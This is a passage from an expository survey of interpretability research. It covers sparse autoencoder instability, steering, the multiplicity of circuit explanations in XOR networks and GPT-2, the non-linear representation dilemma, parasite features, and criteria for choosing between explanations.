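Leask and colleagues (2025) questioned whether larger autoencoders get closer to the right list of features. Some features in a larger autoencoder captured information that a smaller one had missed, while others were finer versions of features the smaller one already had. They then trained a second autoencoder on the feature directions of the first. It broke a feature for Einstein into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". A person may think of Einstein as one concept or as a combination of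 several, and the experiments did not show which description fits the model.

Defenders have two main replies. First, Song and colleagues argued in 2025 that researchers can make features much more consistent by choosing the autoencoder well. They reported an average match of 0.80, on a scale up to 1, between separate runs on a language model's activations. That is an average over matched pairs, so it isn't directly comparable to Paulo and Belrose's count of shared features.

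Williams and colleagues reply that a network need not have one true set of parts. Biologists study ecosystems, organisms and cells without deciding which level is the real one, and different ways of dividing a network could likewise serve different purposes. This makes instability less of a problem for someone who wants to control a model, but the reply is harder to reconcile with the claim that a particular list of features shows which human concepts the network has. In their 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues still count instability between runs, feature splitting and duplicated features among the method's failures.

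### Features in untrained networks

Heap and colleagues (2025) applied sparse autoencoders to untrained language models with random weights. An automated labelling system still scored the resulting features about as highly as those from trained models.

One likely reason is that text has structure before it enters any network. A random network still gives different activations to different words, so an autoencoder can find a feature that is active for one word and easy to label. A good label therefore doesn't show that training produced the feature. Defenders can answer that a score for ease of labeling isn't meant to measure learning, and that the structure of text is a weaker explanation for abstract features, such as one for a topic across several languages. Studies of autoencoder features need an untrained network for comparison, just as studies of similarity between networks do.

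### Steering with features

Researchers can also steer a model by changing the activation of one of these features. In 2024, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic found a feature in the company's language model Claude 3 Sonnet that was active for mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge. When they held the feature's activation at ten times its normal maximum, the model described itself as the bridge.

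This is evidence that the direction plays a functional role, as well as activating alongside the concept, and the effect is more dramatic than any in the work on single units. But ten times the normal maximum is far outside the model's usual range. The experiment shows that amplifying the direction can make the model write about the bridge. To show that the direction is necessary, researchers would also have to remove it and find that the model no longer handled text about the bridge correctly.

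Simpler methods have also outperformed such features at steering models and detecting concepts. In a 2025 benchmark called AxBench, Wu and colleagues found that ordinary prompts steered language models better than sparse autoencoders did, and that the difference between the average activations with and without a concept was better for detecting it. The same year, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that linear probes were better than autoencoders at recognising harmful requests, and made work on autoencoders a lower priority.

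Arad, Mueller and Belinkov replied in 2025 that researchers had often steered with the wrong features. They gave each feature one score for how well it matched patterns in the input and another for how clearly it affected the output. Choosing features by their effect on the output made steering two to three times as effective, which brought autoencoders close to methods that use labelled examples. The same feature rarely scored highly on both measures, so a feature that is active for a concept is often not the best one for making the model write about it.

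## Several interpretations that fit the same network

Networks with the same outputs can differ inside, so outputs alone don't show what each part of a network represents. A researcher who has the network's weights can also record every activation, switch off any unit and copy activations from one input to another. These tests don't always settle the question either, because in some networks small enough to search exhaustively, thousands of different accounts of the interior pass them.

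### Two ways to look for an algorithm

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two strategies for explaining how a network computes its answers. One is to look for a circuit, a subset of units and connections that leads from inputs to outputs, and then work out what each unit in it does. The other is to propose an algorithm and search the network for parts that behave like the algorithm's steps.

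Researchers who start with circuits check the circuit error, which is the share of inputs for which the circuit alone gives a different answer from the whole network:

circuit error = 1 − (inputs with the same answer) / (all inputs)

If the circuit and the full network agree on 97 of 100 inputs, the error is 0.03. An error of zero shows that the circuit is enough to produce the network's answers, but the network may not depend on the circuit, because other parts might do the same job.

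Researchers who start with an algorithm use interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). Take XOR, a function that gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. One algorithm for it computes u, "at least one input is 1", and v, "not both inputs are 1", and gives 1 if both are true. Suppose a researcher thinks that a certain unit carries v. She can test this in three steps:

1. Run the algorithm and the network on a base input, (1, 0). Both u and v are true, so the answer is 1.
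2. Run them on a source input, (1, 1). Now v is false. Record the unit's activation.
3. Run the base input again, but use the source's value for v in the algorithm and the recorded activation in the network. The algorithm now gives 0.

If the network also gives 0, this pair of inputs counts as a match. IIA is the share of pairs that match, so 14 matches among the 16 possible pairs would give 0.875. A high score is evidence for both of Freiesleben's conditions, because the unit's activation must vary with v and the output must depend on that activation.

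### The XOR network

Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute XOR. They ran every circuit in it with the rest of the network removed and found 85 with zero error. For each of these circuits, they found an average of 535.8 ways to label the units as logic gates, such as AND or OR, that were consistent with the activations, or about 45,500 interpretations in all. They also tried only two algorithms and found 159 ways of mapping them onto the network with perfect interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), including at least one for each algorithm.

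A second XOR network in the paper shows how one unit can have two labels. One unit in its first hidden layer has three activation levels, ordered by how many inputs are 1. A researcher has to draw a line between two of these levels to get a yes-or-no label. One line makes the unit mean "not both inputs are 1", and the other makes it mean "neither input is 1". Either label works if the other units have suitable labels, and the circuit containing this unit has 24 consistent interpretations.

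Part of this ambiguity comes from requiring yes-or-no labels, since "how many inputs are 1" describes the unit without a choice. Some interpretations also differ only in cases that can't arise. Whenever "neither" is true, "not both" is also true, so a later unit that computes "neither or not both" always has the same value as one that repeats "not both". The 85 circuits may also include some that are just a smaller perfect circuit plus idle connections. The totals therefore overstate the number of truly different explanations. The tests also rule out many formulas, since only 4 of the 56 formulas for XOR that Méloux and colleagues tried had a valid mapping in the second network.

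As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of mappings from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates. This result fits Huh and colleagues' argument that more tasks leave fewer suitable representations.

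Nobody can list every circuit in a large network, but Méloux and colleagues examined the last few layers of one that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits there. If the earlier layers contain at least one valid circuit, the whole network has at least 3,209.

For claims about concepts, finding two labels that fit one unit is a bigger problem than finding one concept in two places. Two circuits might both represent "not both", just as two units might both respond to cats. But if "not both" and "neither" described one unit equally well, it would be wrong to say that the unit simply is the concept "neither".

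### How a researcher's choices change the circuit

In larger networks, researchers use approximate search methods that require many choices. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, tested how much these choices matter for GPT-2 small. The model had to complete sentences such as "When Ana and Ben met, Ben gave a book to", where the right answer is "Ana". Mahale wanted to know whether circuits could support the technical documentation that the EU's AI Act requires. For that purpose, two competent analysts should reach compatible conclusions.

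Mahale ran 15,840 combinations of settings from published software, such as how to switch off a component and how to score a circuit. Of these, 7,561 produced a circuit. The median pair of circuits had only 4% of their combined connections in common. Mahale then used a fixed rule to turn each circuit into a short statement about which layers mattered most and how many components were involved. Two combinations of settings led to different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement attributed the behaviour to early layers, and the second most common attributed it to late layers.

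Agreeing on how to score circuits reduced the disagreement only to 59.4%. When Mahale compared circuits of the same size and considered only which layers mattered, the disagreement fell to 27.1%, compared with 38.2% for random circuits. The search methods therefore produced more agreement than chance would, but not enough for two analysts to rely on getting the same result.

This problem differs from the one in the XOR network, where every circuit that was counted reproduced the network's answers. In Mahale's study, the sets of sentences that different circuits got right overlapped barely more than chance would predict, so many of the circuits can't have been faithful copies of the same computation. Stricter standards for circuits might remove some of the disagreement. The study also covers only one model and one task.

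### When any algorithm fits

A concept may lie in a direction rather than a unit, so researchers often rotate a layer's activations before they look for an algorithm's steps. They can train the rotation to make IIA as high as possible, a method called distributed alignment search. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, examined what happens if the search can use any reversible map instead of just a rotation. They proved that every algorithm for a task then fits every network that does the task, under four further conditions:

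- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital pictures are.
- Different inputs always have different activations, in every layer.
- Every layer has some activations that lead to each possible answer.
- The network has enough units and layers to hold the algorithm's steps.

Roughly, a complicated enough map can recover the input from the network's activations, compute the algorithm's steps itself, and turn any swapped values into activations that produce the algorithm's answer. The IIA is then perfect, even though the map performs the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

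Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps on language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, using the same kind of sentence as Mahale. The algorithm's one intermediate step recorded which of the two names came first in the second part of the sentence. A flexible map reached nearly perfect IIA even on models with random weights, which can't do the task. With rotations, IIA in the largest model rose roughly as the model improved, and came close to perfect only after full training.

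*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that even a given network and a given algorithm can have several maps between them. A high IIA could therefore support the conclusion that a part of the network is the concept C, meaning that the network uses that part as C when nobody interferes. Or it could support the conclusion that treating the part as C is useful, for instance for changing the network's answers. Researchers have proposed four responses to this ambiguity, and not all of them support the first conclusion.

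### Restricting the permitted mappings

The simplest response is to allow only single units or rotations. This is reasonable because a network's next layer begins with weighted sums, which can easily extract information that lies along a direction. The theorem about arbitrary maps doesn't apply to rotations.

But restricting the search requires an assumption about how networks store information. Some small networks store sequences of symbols in a way that no rotation reveals, so a researcher who allowed only rotations would miss what they do. Sutter and colleagues call this a dilemma, because an unrestricted search can find any interpretation, while a restricted search is only as reliable as its assumption.

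Simple maps can also find features that the network doesn't use. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a hypothetical change to a language model. Suppose the model has a unit n that is negative for singular subjects and positive for plural ones, and its sign determines whether the next verb is "is" or "are". Someone adds a unit g, which is −1 for "man" and 1 for "woman" but has no outgoing weights, so it can't affect anything. If n is −0.5 for both words, the activations (g, n) are (−1, −0.5) for "man" and (1, −0.5) for "woman".

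A rotation can pick out the direction halfway between the two units. If a researcher replaces the "man" sentence's value along that direction with the "woman" sentence's value, the "man" sentence's activations become (0, 0.5). Now n is positive, so the model writes "are". The model seems to choose the verb by the subject's gender, although g does nothing. The swap has connected a direction that separates men from women with another that controls the verb. The 2026 study calls the result a parasite feature and found one in a real model with a billion parameters.

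Llama 3.1 8B, a less artificial case, adds two-digit numbers almost perfectly. A natural hypothesis is that it records whether to carry a one from the units column. Researchers could not find this step using rotations, but they could with a slightly more flexible linear map. Swapping the supposed carry changed the answer as the hypothesis predicted, for instance from 91 to 81 for 27 + 64. The researchers then removed the two directions that the map had used, and accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing two random directions left it at about 99.1%. This is good evidence that Llama does not carry using those two directions, though it doesn't prove that Llama never uses them, because models can sometimes make up for a missing part.

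Sutter and colleagues found another warning sign in the same model. The direction that separated sums with a carry from sums without one was at right angles to the direction that changed the answer. For real subject-verb agreement, a single direction could both separate the cases and change the answer.

Requiring a simple map excludes the most contrived interpretations, but high interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) then shows only that treating a direction as "carry" is useful for changing the model's answers. To conclude that the direction represents the carry, a researcher also needs evidence that the model relies on it in ordinary sums.

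### Ranking explanations by their virtues

In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) start from a real disagreement, in which two research teams published incompatible explanations of the same model on the same task. They propose choosing between such rivals by explanatory virtues, which are properties that they take to be signs of truth. Four of these bear most directly on circuits:

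- *Simplicity*: the explanation involves few entities, or has a short description.
- *Unification*: it connects several observations instead of treating each one separately.
- *Fruitfulness*: it is accurate about data that nobody used to form it.
- *Being hard to vary*: no small change to it would improve its accuracy by more than it added in complexity.

They define each virtue mathematically. For a given set of observations, the measure behind unification is

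log [P(all the observations | E) / Π P(each observation | E)]

where E is the explanation and Π means multiplying the separate probabilities together. Suppose E gives each of two observations a probability of 0.5. If it treats them as unrelated, the probability of both is 0.25 and the score is zero. If it implies that they always occur together, the probability of both is 0.5, and the score is log 2, or one bit.

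By these standards, circuits do well on accuracy and testability but badly on unification. Researchers usually study one behaviour at a time and give a circuit little credit for sharing parts with the circuit for a related task.

Explanations can rank differently in simplicity depending on whether we count their entities or measure the length of their descriptions. Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider it an open question which measure is right. Méloux and colleagues found that simplicity could not single out one explanation in their networks, and they doubt that an explanation should be rejected for using one more unit than a completely different one.

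It is also unclear why the simplest account of a network should be the true one. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* suggests that networks and people both tend to learn compact solutions, so a compact algorithm is more likely to be the one that training found. But later measurements counted against the Clock, a simple account of how a network does modular addition, which is a reason not to rely on this argument.

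Simplicity and unification can therefore support "this part is C" only as far as training favours simple, unified solutions. Someone who doubts that it does, or who shares van Fraassen's view that accepting an explanation doesn't require believing it, can still rank explanations by these criteria, but only to choose a convenient description. Fruitfulness is stronger evidence because new data can show that an explanation is wrong.

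### Predictions about new cases

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that researchers should state exactly what causal claim they are making and what evidence would support it. A successful probe doesn't show that the model itself uses the activations as a concept. Successful steering doesn't show this either, and gives a researcher only what the paper calls a control handle.

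Joshi and colleagues checked 186 claims in 50 papers and found that readers could take about half of the claims to mean more than the evidence showed. For example, researchers often wrote of "the" circuit for a behaviour when they had found only one that worked. Joshi and colleagues blame the field's unsettled vocabulary more than unreliable results.

They compare the problem to two iron filings that look and weigh the same, though only one is magnetised. Only a magnet reveals the difference. Similarly, an experiment can decide between two labels only if they predict different results. For example, if the three-level XOR unit simply meant "neither input is 1", swapping its activations for one 1 and for two 1s should not change the output, because the label is false in both cases.

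As evidence that a steering direction stands for a concept, Joshi and colleagues would want it to work on other kinds of input, leave other concepts unchanged, and ideally combine with changes elsewhere in the model as the explanation predicts. Flexible maps can fail the first test. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on one set of names and tested it on another, its interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) was low, so it had learned about particular names rather than a general step in the model.

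*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* reaches a similar position from a different starting point. It accepts that, in a minimal sense, a network implements every algorithm that can be mapped onto it, because researchers can use the mapping to control the network. But it argues that not every such algorithm explains what the network does, and it proposes prediction as the test of which ones do.

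A child might see two shapes and two faces and have to say whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the items match in both pairs or differ in both. If she compares the items in each pair and then compares the results, she should also manage with arrows in place of faces, provided she can tell up from down. If she can but still fails, the state in her mind that seemed to mean "same" meant at most "same expression". The paper cites evidence that this kind of prediction works for language models too, since finding the internal variables for a task helped researchers predict how a model would do on variants of it, such as one with prices in another currency.

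Testing on new inputs alone is not enough. The map for carrying worked on sums it had not been trained on, and only the further tests suggested that Llama added in some other way. The best evidence combines new kinds of input with new kinds of intervention, including removal.

Of the four responses, only this one could by itself support the claim "this part is the concept C". The part would have to play C's role when nobody intervenes on the network, and the rival labels would have to lead to different predictions that turned out to be wrong. The part wouldn't have to be the only place where the network represents C. The conclusion would remain open to revision, since someone might think of another rival label.

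### Accepting several explanations

Méloux and colleagues mention the view that an explanation need not be unique as long as it helps people predict or control a system. Physicists, for example, use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which describe different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. Neel Nanda and others argued similarly in 2025 that researchers studying networks should choose practical test tasks and judge their methods by the results, not by whether they have found the model's true parts.

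Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a test task is evidence about the real goal only if it rules out explanations that would pass the test but fail in the cases that matter. They cite probes that were built on sparse autoencoder features and failed when the data changed. A researcher who has not investigated what the features represent cannot predict when such failures will happen.

On this approach, a researcher can say only that treating a part as C is useful for the purposes someone has tested. For example, treating the two directions as the carry is useful for lowering the tens digit of Llama's answers, because swapping them has that effect. They would be little help in predicting whether Llama will carry correctly in longer sums, because the model adds almost as well without them.
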